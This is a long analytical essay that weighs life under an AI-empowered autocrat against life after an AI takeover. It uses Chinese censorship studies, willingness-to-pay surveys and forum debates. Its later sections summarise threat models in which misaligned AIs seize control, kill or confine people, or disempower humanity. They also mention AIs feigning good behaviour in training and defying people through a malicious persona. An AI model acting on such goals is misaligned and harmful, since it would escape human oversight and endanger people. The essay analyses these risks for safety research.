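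Neither method can separate opponents from people who don't care. Someone who leaves Xi off their count may hate him or may never think about him. The numbers are still far enough below 90 percent that direct surveys in China deserve little trust as measures of support for the party. But they are high enough that more than half the population probably does sincerely support it.

That support would mean more if people had formed it with access to other sources of news.

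### Beijing students and the uncensored internet

In 2015 the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang began an experiment, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), to find out what students would do if they could get around censorship. They recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing. Some kept using the censored internet, and the others received a free tool that bypassed the state's blocks for 18 months. For four of those months, Chen and Yang also gave some of the students with the tool small rewards for visiting Western news sites. They could see which foreign websites the students with the tool visited, and they repeatedly surveyed all the students about what they knew and believed.

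The free tool would have let students read about their own government's scandals with a few clicks. Nearly half of those who had only this tool never used it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on blocked news sites.

Even after the rewards stopped, the students who had received them spent 435 percent more time on foreign news sites and trusted those sites more. About 23 percent of them paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. Fear of punishment is unlikely to have kept them away before, since the change lasted and the rewards had not made foreign news any safer to read.

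They also became more pessimistic about China's economy, less satisfied with the government and more likely to want different institutions. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, they were 42 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64 percent more likely to consider studying abroad. Across all measures, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. A higher percentile means more informed and more critical. The shift was modest for a year and a half, and was largest among students from disadvantaged backgrounds, who had fewer other ways to get uncensored news.

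The news did not spread far. Having a roommate who was reading foreign sites and knew about a censored event made a student 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated from this that censorship would survive even if many more students had free access, as long as nobody encouraged them to use it. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had treated censorship as "just a story about the supply of information" and neglected the demand.

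An adaptive preference is one that has narrowed to fit the options a person is allowed. The students' lack of interest in foreign news looks like an example, because many of them wanted it once they had tried it. Similarly, when people under an autocracy say in a survey that they don't miss their freedom, they may mean it but might still change their minds after a few months of having it.

Chen and Yang favour a simpler explanation. The students may always have wanted accurate news but underestimated how useful the foreign sites were. Chen and Yang compare the result to a study in Kenya, in which villagers who had once received subsidised mosquito nets were willing to pay more for another a year later. The villagers had wanted protection from malaria all along, and had learned that nets work. If the same is true of the students, they were mistaken about how to get what they wanted, which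 is easier to fix than a weakened desire. The experiment can't show whether the students had mistaken beliefs or a weakened desire for accurate news.

The study also can't show that people in general would come to value freedom if they tried it. More than three quarters of the students who had got used to foreign news did not pay to keep it. The students all attended universities in the capital, and reading a newspaper is only a small part of political freedom.

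### Putting a price on democracy

Researchers can also find out how much people value freedom by making them choose between it and something else. In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) asked people in Brazil, France and the United States which imaginary society they would rather live in. The societies differed in whether they were democratic, in people's incomes and in other features.

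Researchers vary the features at random, so they can work out how much each one affects the choice and convert that effect into money. As an invented example, suppose free elections make people 20 percentage points more likely to choose a society, and doubling their income makes them 10 points more likely. Elections are then worth two doublings of income, so the average person would want four times the income to live without them.

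In all three countries, an overwhelming majority valued democratic institutions above every other consideration, including income. A minority in each country preferred authoritarian rule.

Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot studied a much wider range of goods in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). They compiled 136 aspects of a good life from philosophy, psychology and economics, and had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that offered a little more of some aspects and a little less of others. They used these choices to estimate how much weight people give to a small improvement in each aspect. The weights are relative, so they don't translate directly into dollars.

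Respondents gave high weight to happiness and life satisfaction, but also to family, health, security, living by one's values, and freedom. When they voted on imaginary national policies, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power came near the top. If these answers are sincere, people want some things, including protection from the powerful, for more than the good feelings they bring.

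None of the respondents had to live in the society they picked. Americans and French people learn at school that democracy is good, and some may have given the answer that sounded respectable, just as some Chinese people do when they praise Xi. The samples also leave out almost everyone with experience of autocracy, whose answers would be the most useful. No respondents were living under one, although older Brazilians could remember the dictatorship that ended in 1985.

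Some people have faced a similar choice in real life. After the national security law came into force in Hong Kong, Britain offered visas to residents born before the handover and their families, and more than 150,000 people moved there. Many left well-paid careers for worse jobs. But millions of Indians have left a democracy to work in Gulf monarchies where they can never become voters. They were much poorer to begin with, most plan to go home, and their families still live in India. The two groups differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much material welfare people in general would give up for freedom, but it does suggest that the amount depends heavily on how well off they already are.

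### Extreme wealth and permanent rule

These surveys use incomes that respondents can imagine earning. A superintelligence might make everyone a hundred times richer, and how much freedom people would give up for that depends on how the value of money changes as they get more of it.

In the invented example, elections were worth two doublings of income. If that held at every income level, multiplying everyone's income by a hundred, which is more than six doublings, would easily make up for losing the vote. But suppose extra money stops mattering once a person has good health, a comfortable home and time to enjoy them. Then no amount of extra money would compensate people who already had those things for losing their freedom. Both assumptions fit the choices people make at today's incomes, so the surveys can't show which is right.

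The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used decades of surveys to argue that people who grow up with material security care more about self-expression and having a say, and less about order and economic growth. The Chinese evidence is mixed. In an online survey, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu found that support for political liberalisation was more common among richer, better-educated city people. Carter and his co-authors found no sign that such people supported the party less, and university graduates supported it somewhat more. These findings are compatible, since someone may want more freedom and still trust the party to grant it. They may not carry over to a future in which AI can supply almost anything a person asks for, because the material gap between that person and a Shanghai lawyer is much larger than the gap between the lawyer and a poor farmer.

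The surveys also leave out permanence. Someone who chooses a rich autocracy on a questionnaire is probably picturing a country like Singapore or the Emirates, which they could leave and which might change. Their answer doesn't mean they would accept that their grandchildren could never choose a government, however bad the ruler. Elections are valuable partly as insurance against a bad ruler, and that insurance should be worth much more if there is no other way to remove him.

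People born long after an autocrat had taken control might not miss freedom, and a survey could find them highly satisfied. Their answers would be hard to interpret for the same reason the Beijing students' answers were before they had read any foreign news. Because an uncensored internet existed outside China, Chen and Yang could show it to the students and test whether their lack of interest would last. Nobody could run that experiment if one ruler controlled the whole world's information.

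## Arguments about whether a ruler with advanced AI would keep people well off

Nobody can test by experiment how a ruler with advanced AI would treat people, and there is no historical precedent, because every government so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers. Some argue that a ruler who needed none of them would have no reason to hurt people, while others argue that he would have no reason to help them.

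### Why generosity might become cheap

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, made the hopeful argument in August 2026. It goes roughly like this:

1. Most people, including most powerful people, wish others more good than harm, even if only slightly.
2. Rulers have mostly caused suffering because they wanted resources, made mistakes or feared losing power.
3. A ruler with aligned superintelligence would have more resources than he could use, excellent advice, and no one able to overthrow him.
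4. Making everyone well off would cost him almost nothing, since he would only have to tell the AI to do it.
5. Even slight goodwill would therefore be enough.

Most of Herd's examples are about why past rulers did harm. In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan, a region near Moscow, promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. To do it, the chief had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed, and he killed himself the following year. A loyal superintelligence would have known that the promise was absurd, and would have had no career reason to hide this. Herd blames greed for other atrocities, such as those that King Leopold II of Belgium's agents committed in the Congo to get rubber. A ruler with robots could get rubber without hurting anyone.

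Better information would have prevented some of the deaths in the Great Leap Forward, but Mao dismissed the minister who gave him such information. A ruler who hates bad news could likewise tell his AI not to report it.

Herd also expects secure power to improve people. He argues that kings became suspicious and cruel because losing the throne often meant losing their lives. A ruler with nothing to fear could spend centuries thinking about what he wanted, with an honest AI to answer his questions. One commenter replied that comfort tends to make people complacent, and that many rethink their lives only when something is wrong. Herd answered that his argument doesn't require the ruler to improve, because the average person's current values would already produce good results.

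Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of a truly horrible one, under someone such as a sadist, at 1 to 10 percent. Together, the two ranges leave almost no probability for a mediocre outcome. They are guesses, as Herd says he has spent limited time on the question and has found almost no other close analysis of it. A good outcome in his sense need not be a free one, since he would count a future locked into a ruler's traditional values as fairly good if everyone in it were happy.

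### How small a share would be enough

The world produces roughly $110 trillion of goods and services a year, or about $14,000 per person. If AI multiplied this by a hundred and the ruler kept 99 percent, the remaining 1 percent would equal everything the world produces today. Shared equally, it would give each person about $14,000 a year, well over twice the average disposable income in China in 2024.

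The result depends on both the growth and the share. This table gives each person's yearly income, assuming that the population stays the same.

| World output compared with today | Ruler shares 1% | Ruler shares 0.1% |
|--|--|--|
| 10 times | $1,400 | $140 |
| 100 times | $14,000 | $1,400 |
| 1,000 times | $140,000 | $14,000 |

If AI increased economic output per person a thousandfold, a very selfish ruler could still leave everyone comfortable, but if the increase were only tenfold, someone living on 1 percent of the average income would be poor by today's standards in most countries.

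People could lose their jobs long before output rises a hundredfold, which would take about 156 years at 3 percent annual growth and about 18 years at 30 percent, a rate no large economy has ever sustained. If AI replaced most workers when output had only doubled, a 1 percent share would come to $280 a year per person. Herd accepts that the transition could be bad, and says he is mainly trying to predict where things would settle afterwards.

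Superintelligence also can't make everything abundant. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even while entertainment was almost free. They describe an economy that humans no longer control, but a ruler who wanted an inhabited valley for a data centre would also have to choose between building there and letting people stay, however rich he was.

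### Herd's debate with cousin_it

Herd developed his argument in a debate with another LessWrong writer, cousin_it, about whether obedient superintelligence would be more dangerous in a few hands or in many. Both would prefer that nobody built it. They exchanged drafts for about a month, revising them around ten times, and still disagreed when they published the final versions.

cousin_it thinks the size of the gap in power matters more than the ruler's character or circumstances. Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly during the same years. In Belgium he had to work with an elected parliament, while he ruled the Congo as his personal possession. This is a useful comparison because the ruler is the same man in both places. But Leopold also wanted rubber from the Congolese, so it can't show how he would have treated them if he had wanted nothing.

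According to cousin_it, the early United States is a closer parallel because it treated Native Americans terribly even though it did not need their labour. Herd replies that settlers wanted Native Americans' land. In all these cases, the powerful side wanted to take something, and real abundance would weaken that motive.

Another of cousin_it's objections is that even a ruler with unlimited wealth might spend it on creatures he prefers to existing humans. He could design new ones, or keep the people he liked and discard the rest. A ruler with slightly more goodwill than ill will towards people in general could still prefer some of them to others.

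cousin_it cites homelessness as a test of goodwill, because rich societies could largely prevent it and don't. More than 770,000 people were homeless in the United States on one night in January 2024. But housing them would take taxes, building permits and the agreement of many officials and neighbours, while Herd's ruler could do it by giving an order.

Economists have tested something closer to the ruler's choice. In a "dictator game", a researcher gives money to one player, who decides how much, if any, to pass to a stranger. Christoph Engel reviewed more than a hundred such experiments in 2011 and found that players gave away 28 percent on average, while just over a third gave nothing. The average would be ample in Herd's future, but people would depend on one ruler, who could give much less than average. The players also knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made them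 more generous. And when John List let players take money from the stranger as well as give it, only about one in ten gave anything.

The two writers also disagree about whether the ruler would listen to good advice. cousin_it expects rulers to insist on AI that flatters and obeys them, and notes that the US government has already demanded that Anthropic, an American AI company, let it use the company's AI without restrictions. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter its owner only if he asked it to, and that he would remember having asked. That memory might embarrass some people, but many powerful men have knowingly hired flatterers.

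cousin_it expects that if several rulers each had their own AI, they would put their wealth into competing with each other, and those who spent least on ordinary people would win. Herd thinks the competition would be brief, and that even 1 percent of a fast-growing economy would make people richer than ever. The danger from competition seems real for a Chinese government racing an American one, but it would disappear if one ruler controlled the whole world.

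### Why rulers have needed their people

The pessimistic argument starts with why governments provide for people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence the state openly, for example by voting, but also because it cannot function without them. Their taxes fund it. They serve as its soldiers and police officers, who may refuse orders or let a hated government fall, and as the officials and judges who apply its laws and can do so leniently.

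Even dictators have had to build schools, because a modern economy needs people who can read. According to Kulveit and his co-authors, investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies after two generations.

*Intelligence Curse*, an online essay about AI that replaces human labour, argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because these people bring in money and can vote or revolt against those in charge. An autocrat with superintelligence would have neither reason to do so. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, for example, but a government that no longer needed educated workers would have no financial reason to pay for schools. Most people would depend at best on "benevolent charity".

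States have come to care much more about their people over the past few centuries, and the essay gives three causes. Moral ideas changed, countries became rich enough to help the poor, and governments gained from having healthy, educated citizens. AI would make helping people even more affordable, but governments would no longer gain from doing so. Nobody knows how it would affect moral ideas.

Rulers with advanced AI are usually compared to the rulers of oil states. According to research cited in the essay, oil-rich autocrats tend to be generous when they fear a revolt. An AI that could spot every conspiracy and control every drone would remove that fear.

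The argument has a weakness, because being needed protects people only if they can refuse, leave or fight back. Leopold needed the Congolese to gather rubber, so his agents took hostages and cut off hands to force them to do it. American planters also needed enslaved people, and Russian nobles needed serfs. People in such a position might be better off under a ruler who had robots to do the work instead.

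### Whose support a ruler has to buy

Selectorate theory, which Besley and Kudamatsu drew on, makes the idea of leverage more precise. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues developed it in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call the supporters a leader needs to stay in office the winning coalition. It may be half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred people in a dictatorship. A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as money or monopolies, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water.

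A self-interested ruler with $10 billion to spend could build clinics worth $500 to every person in the country, including his supporters. If he needs only 1,000 supporters, he can instead pay them $10 million each, which they will much prefer. If he needs 50 million, he can pay them only $200 each, so building the clinics is a better way to keep their support.

An autocrat whose AI ran the army and the police could stay in power without a winning coalition. But selectorate theory is about what leaders must spend to stay in power. They can spend anything left over as they like, and some have spent it on palaces and others on the public. An autocrat who needed no supporters could spend the whole economy's output this way.

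A ruler might still feed people who had lost their leverage, but nothing would force the ruler to do so. Herd agrees, writing that how subjects are treated would depend wholly on the ruler's preferences. The two sides disagree about what those preferences would be and how long they would last.

### What OscarD expects from the Chinese Communist Party

OscarD's October 2025 post *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* applies the question to China's ruling party. OscarD judges that future mainly by people's welfare and puts no separate value on democracy or human rights, but notes that valuing them separately would make it look considerably worse.

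A ruler with advanced AI might keep people well off by planning the economy better. Centrally planned economies have done badly partly because no office could process as much information as a market does. A superintelligence might be able to, and would probably avoid another Great Leap Forward. A commenter on *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* doubted this, because an economy full of AI could be far too complex for even a superintelligence to plan. Another commenter expected copies of the same AI to avoid this problem by making decisions locally.

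OscarD also expects today's persecution of minorities to matter little to the total, because the vast majority of people in such a future would probably be culturally Han Chinese. The state might assimilate minorities, perhaps brutally, or include few of them when it settled space. This argument is about an average over trillions of future people, which could be high even if Uyghurs alive today and their children were treated terribly.

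The post is more hopeful about everyday speech. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the government, its leaders might have less to fear from critics. Small drones could stop anyone who turned violent, so the police would not need to watch for dangerous opinions. Chinese censorship in the early 2010s gives this argument some support, since censors removed calls to gather much more readily than insults to officials.

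OscarD doubts the prediction too, because authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly in power. Speech that can't change anything may also add little to people's lives. OscarD still tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than people have in China now.

But some rulers control people because they want admiration or want everyone to share their beliefs, not only because they fear revolt. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* suggests that the party could use AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity better than human officials can. Surveillance that once took thousands of police officers would also cost almost nothing. Cheap AI therefore makes both repression and generosity easier, and even a ruler who only mildly dislikes dissent could afford to suppress it.

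### Whether the party would share the wealth

One commenter on OscarD's post argued that the party, being at least nominally communist, was more likely than American capitalists to spread the gains from AI widely, but admitted that it might keep them for itself. OscarD was unsure, replying that people who were no longer economically useful might need political power to protect their interests, but that the party would probably still care enough to give them something.

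In the discussion under Tomás B.'s post, Jackson Wagner gave Xi Jinping credit for trying to reduce inequality, but found him oddly unconcerned with people's everyday hardships. He noted that during slowdowns China's government has preferred investing in industry to giving consumers money, and that Xi has advised young people to "eat bitterness", a Chinese expression for enduring hardship.

Wagner was right that Xi has spoken against "welfarism". In a speech to senior officials in August 2021, which the party journal *Qiushi* published that October, Xi called common prosperity an essential requirement of socialism. He said it meant prosperity for everyone, though not equal shares, and that people should get rich through hard work and innovation. He also warned that even when China is much richer, the state must not promise too much or fall into a "welfarism" that supports lazy people. That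 December he also argued that some Latin American governments had ruined their finances with high benefits, which are difficult to cut once people have them.

AI could remove the financial reason, though not necessarily the moral one, since Xi was explicitly talking about a richer China. But he was picturing an economy that still depended on human work. If AI does all the work better, nobody can get rich through hard work, and a party that wanted common prosperity would have to hand out money or give up the goal.

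China's current pensions suggest that the Communist Party won't necessarily provide generous benefits just because it can afford them. In 2023 rural pensioners and others outside the employees' scheme received a little over 200 yuan ($30) a month on average, while retired urban employees received more than 3,000. Rural people had paid in much less, but the government could easily afford to raise their pensions substantially.

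In 2025 the Chinese government introduced a national cash benefit of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. Births had been falling for years, and it badly wanted more future workers. The authorities have also publicised court rulings that protect workers whom employers want to replace with AI, according to a New York Times report cited in *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*. This may show concern for workers, but any government that fears protest would also want to prevent mass unemployment. Both policies help people whom the party still has some reason to need or fear, so they don't show how it would treat people it neither needed nor feared.

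### What a ruler can afford and what people can count on

The argument that advanced AI would make generosity cheap concerns only whether a ruler could afford to keep people well off. Guaranteeing that he will do so requires a check on his power, such as a court that can order him to pay or voters who can replace him if he stops. Without such a check, he can withdraw a benefit whenever he likes, attach conditions to it or give it only to some people.

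Even a ruler who was not unusually cruel might offer everyone a good income but stop paying anyone who insulted him or left the official religion. In Kuwait, free healthcare, housing loans and most state jobs depend on citizenship. After the emir suspended parliament in 2024, his government took citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marriage.

Generous payments can even increase a ruler's power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state depends on the people it taxes, and that this dependence reverses when people live on state payments. Someone with a company salary and savings in a bank can annoy the government and still support themselves, but someone who gets food, housing and medicine from the ruler's AI risks losing all three, even if the ruler has never threatened to cut anyone off.

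A small yearly risk of withdrawal also adds up. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that the ruler, or whoever succeeds him, permanently stops providing for people. The chance that the payments last through an eighty-year life is then 0.99^80, or about 45 percent. The risk might fall as the ruler became more settled in his views, which is roughly what Herd expects, or rise as he aged or a son replaced him.

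The ruler could in principle remove the risk by ordering his AI to keep providing for everyone and to ignore any later order to stop. Herd doubts that a secure ruler would commit himself to a fixed path, because he would lose some of his own freedom. Herd's optimism depends partly on the ruler staying free to correct his mistakes, but that freedom would also let him stop providing for people.

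## Estimates of what an AI takeover would do to ordinary people

Several writers have estimated how many people would die in an AI takeover and how the survivors would live. All their figures are personal judgements that no event has tested, since no AI has ever taken control from humanity. People can guess how an autocrat would behave from the record of other rulers, but life after an AI takeover would depend on the goals of AI systems that don't exist yet.

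### Four possible outcomes

| | Survival | Material welfare | Personal autonomy | Self-government |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Extinction | Nobody | None | None | None |
| Mass death with survivors | Anywhere from a few people to most | Very low at first | Possibly high, if the AIs ignore them | Local, if the AIs allow it |
| Confinement | A few people or many | Low to high | Almost none | None |
| Comfortable life without control | Nearly everyone | High | Possibly high | Local at most |

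An AI could kill a large share of the population by releasing an engineered virus to weaken its opponents, and then ignore the survivors. The survivors might have no working hospitals or power stations, but they could run their own villages as long as they did not interfere with the AI.

Confinement could be healthier if an AI kept people in sealed shelters with good food and medicine while it used the rest of the Earth for something else. *Living with AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes possible survivors as "tightly managed pets or biological insurance". They would not choose where they lived or what they did all day, and the AI might decide whether they had children.

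If an AI takeover left people comfortable, an 80-year-old woman would keep her flat and garden. Her town might elect a mayor, but the AIs could overrule the mayor at any time.

One outcome can also lead to another. For example, a war with AI systems might kill a third of humanity, and the winners might then look after the survivors.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all living people will die on average, and that there is a 25 percent chance that everyone will. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. He considers three ways people might die.

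| | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|--|--|--|
| Conflict | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| Industrial side effects | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including in extinction |
| Deliberate killing | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |

In a conflict, AIs might kill people to win or to keep power afterwards. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. Failed takeovers could also kill many people. But an AI might spare people because it needed human allies for a while. His figures for conflict apply to takeovers in which industry doesn't kill everyone.

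The industrial deaths would be a side effect of AIs building factories and power plants as fast as possible. This could boil the oceans or break up the biosphere for materials, and nobody could survive that without protection.

Deliberate killing means an AI wants people dead as an end in itself, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely but possible, since AIs learn so much about humans in training that they might end up with strange preferences about people.

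The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of takeovers, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. That adds about 26 percentage points (0.75 × 35) and brings the expected death toll to around half of all people.

His definitions affect these numbers. If an AI rewired everyone's brain so that they loved it, he would count them all as dead. He also excludes cases in which people trade away their power and the AIs mostly keep their side of the deal, so his estimate omits some of the most peaceful ways of losing control.

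### Why slight concern might save most people

Greenblatt agrees that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep humans alive would kill them, but he thinks it would need very little reason to spare them. He estimates that protecting people would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources eventually available to it. A billionth of what the world produces today is about $110,000 a year.

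An AI might care this much because it picked up some human values in training. It might also expect a reward from others who care about humans, such as aliens it could meet as it spread through space. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least slight concern at about 85 percent, and the chance that slight concern would not be enough at about 20 percent. Together these give a 68 percent chance (0.85 × 0.80) that the concern exists and is enough. He raises this somewhat because the AI might care about people a lot or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

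An AI's slight concern for people could fail to protect them if the AI was so impatient that even a month's delay mattered, or if several AIs were racing each other and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. An AI might also never get round to protecting people. Human organisations are bad at small tasks unrelated to their main work, and AIs might be too.

Even if an AI's slight concern for people kept them alive, they might only get a place in a shelter while the oceans boiled. That concern would also do little to stop the AI from killing people to win a war, because losing would deprive the AI of far more than a billionth of what it wanted.

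A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance of slight concern at 10 to 15 percent at most. The commenter argued that it is very difficult to make an AI care about actual humans, and that developers who could do so would probably have prevented the takeover too. An AI that had learned a distorted version of the goal might fill the world with crude simulated humans who constantly praised it. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 12 percent lowers the chance that slight concern exists and is enough from 68 percent to about 10 percent, which would mean that most people die in most takeovers.

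### Levin's more polarised estimate

John Clark Levin, who has discussed Greenblatt's notes on LessWrong, thinks that AI will probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He thinks people would resist desperately rather than let the oceans boil, and that either they would defeat the AI or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also expects defences to fail all at once, just as deaths in a pandemic can jump when hospitals run out of beds.

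Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts would kill about half the passengers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since passengers are all in one place. A disaster can kill a large share of a population without killing everyone, as the Black Death did when it killed between a third and a half of Europeans. Unlike the plague, though, an AI that met resistance might be trying to win.

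Levin also questions whether a rogue AI would weigh trade-offs as carefully as Greenblatt assumes. He argues that when current systems defy people, they have often slipped into a confused or malicious persona. A superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even if sparing them would take almost none of its resources.

Levin estimates a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number alive in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. These figures cover every future, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

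He doesn't explain how he gets the 89 percent, but it matches a simple calculation. If a takeover happens only in the 29 + 8 = 37 percent of futures with many deaths, and half of humanity dies in the middle group, then the average share of humanity killed in a takeover is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89 percent. This assumes that every takeover kills many people. If takeovers that killed almost nobody made up 10 of the other 63 percentage points, the result would be (29 + 4) / 47, or about 70 percent. Levin and Greenblatt may therefore differ partly because they count different things as a takeover.

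### The case for near-certain extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect everyone to die. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, describes their book's central claim as being that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default. The argument for extinction goes roughly like this:

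1. Training doesn't give an AI the goals its developers want. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and humans went on to invent sweeteners with almost none.
2. The AI's actual goals are therefore very unlikely to include any concern for people.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, so the AI would take all it could.
4. People need some of those resources to live, and would be no use to it.

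Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* argues against the hope that a superintelligence would keep people as workers or trading partners, on the grounds that for almost any problem, humans aren't the most efficient solution.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to protect itself against whatever they built next. But an AI that controlled every chip factory could stop people from building a rival without killing them, so the threat of a rival is a reason to disarm humanity but not necessarily to exterminate it. Soares also responds to the objection that humans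 haven't killed all the cows, noting that the number of horses fell dramatically once people had cars.

*Book Review* agrees with the book's thesis but would put "probably" before "dies". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of the book, but says that it proves less than it claims and barely argues for two important premises.

The disagreement with Greenblatt is mostly about step 2. Both sides think that an AI's complete indifference to humans would be fatal. But if keeping people alive would take as few resources as Greenblatt estimates, being nearly certain of extinction requires being nearly certain that the AI would not care about people even slightly, or that it would kill them for some other reason, such as to remove a threat. Imperfect training is a good reason to expect an AI's goals to differ from those its developers intended, but a weaker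 reason to be confident that a system trained on human writing would have no concern for humans at all.

### Nesov's permanent disempowerment

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov expects that AIs will end up in control and that people will most likely live well on a small share of the world's resources.

He explains why AIs would have little reason to treat people badly. Farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because this makes meat cheaper, but a superintelligence would gain nothing from human labour or bodies. Keeping people alive would still require some goodwill. Nesov suggests that if humans discovered a civilisation of octopuses, and could protect it safely using almost no resources, they probably would not let it die out. AIs that learned from human writing might feel the same about humans.

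People would lose most of what humanity might otherwise have had. Nesov counts about four billion galaxies within reach, of which humans would get a tiny part. They could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs, and in the very distant future their energy would run out sooner. The AIs would also prevent humans from doing harm, perhaps by denying them direct access to the physical world. Someone who wanted eighty good years with her family might object to living in a simulation even if she didn't miss the galaxies.

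An AI that preserved humanity using the fewest resources could still let everyone alive today die, as they would in an extinction. Nesov accepts that a superintelligence could do this by storing human DNA and a copy of the internet, then restarting humanity later when this was more convenient.

One critic objected that a billionaire could easily spare you a few dollars and doesn't. Nesov replied that there are too many individuals for billionaires to help them all, whereas humanity is a single, very noticeable cause that would take few resources to preserve. Another critic called the outcome fragile, because AIs would let people die if they cared slightly less and would share power with them if they cared slightly more.

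In the discussion of his post, Nesov guessed there was a 20 percent chance of extinction, a 2 percent chance that humans get a large share of the cosmos, and a 1 percent chance of a future badly at odds with what people would have wanted. This leaves about 77 percent for futures in which people live well but lack control. He includes futures in which people give up control voluntarily, so these are not estimates of what would follow a violent takeover.

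### The chance of takeover and the chance of death

A person can think that an AI takeover is very unlikely but would kill everyone if it happened. A "p(doom)", a guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often doesn't separate how likely a takeover is from how harmful it would be. A low number could reflect confidence that humans will keep control or confidence that AIs would be kind if they took over.

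| | Chance of takeover | If a takeover happens |
|--|--|--|
| Greenblatt | 35 to 40% by 2040 | 25% chance of extinction; about 50% of people die on average |
| Levin | About 37%, by implication | About 89% of people die on average |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Extinction almost certain |
| Nesov | No separate figure | No separate figure; 20% chance of extinction overall |

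In August 2026, months after writing his notes on deaths, Greenblatt told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how likely he thought a takeover was. Multiplying that probability by the estimate in his notes gives someone alive today roughly an 18 to 20 percent chance of dying because of a takeover that happens by 2040.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that such odds can't be determined scientifically. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, but Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, could find only loose comparisons because superhuman AI has no real precedent. Experts also disagree. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Greenblatt's calculations show how his conclusions follow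 from his assumptions, but they don't make those assumptions more reliable.

Greenblatt and Levin disagree about how many people a takeover would kill, but they agree that the disagreement should not change what most people do. Even a bloodless takeover would leave humans without power and probably make the far future much worse. The number of deaths matters a great deal, however, to anyone comparing a takeover with life under an autocrat. China's famine killed about one person in 22, while Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about one in two.

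### Davidson's case that a human would be worse

Davidson compares an AI takeover with one in which a person or small group uses AI to take over the world. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, though he describes his note as rough.

He considers today's AI systems nicer, more patient and more honest than most people. Companies reward them for being kind and can monitor them closely in training, whereas evolution often rewarded humans for being selfish or cruel. A randomly chosen future AI might therefore treat people better than a randomly chosen human would.

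An AI or human that took over the world would probably not be a random one. Suppose, for example, that AIs average 6 out of 10 on how well they would treat people and humans average 5, but that AIs' scores vary much more. If only those who score below 3 ever seize power, the AIs among them might average 1 and the humans 2. The humans who seized power would then treat people better than the AIs that did, even though AIs score higher on average.

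Davidson thinks this effect is real and on balance makes an AI takeover more worrying, but he thinks it is weaker than the example suggests. An AI that took over would clearly have rejected human control, but it might still have fairly good values. It might even have seized power because it wanted to do good and thought people would get in its way. He also expects AIs to care about things humans can understand.

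People who try to seize the world are also more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some would want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI with strange goals would have no such motives. Davidson also expects human rulers to make disastrous mistakes more often than an AI would, unless they took advice from their own AI. But like Herd, he accepts that a secure ruler would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

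### Replies to Davidson

In a comment on Davidson's LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that the argument works if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. He expected developers to rely more on training that rewards an AI for getting results, which could give it much worse values. Davidson makes a similar concession in his note, and AI companies have since come to rely more on this kind of training. Another commenter argued that developers can learn little about a very capable AI from its good behaviour in training, because it would behave well to earn its reward whatever it wanted.

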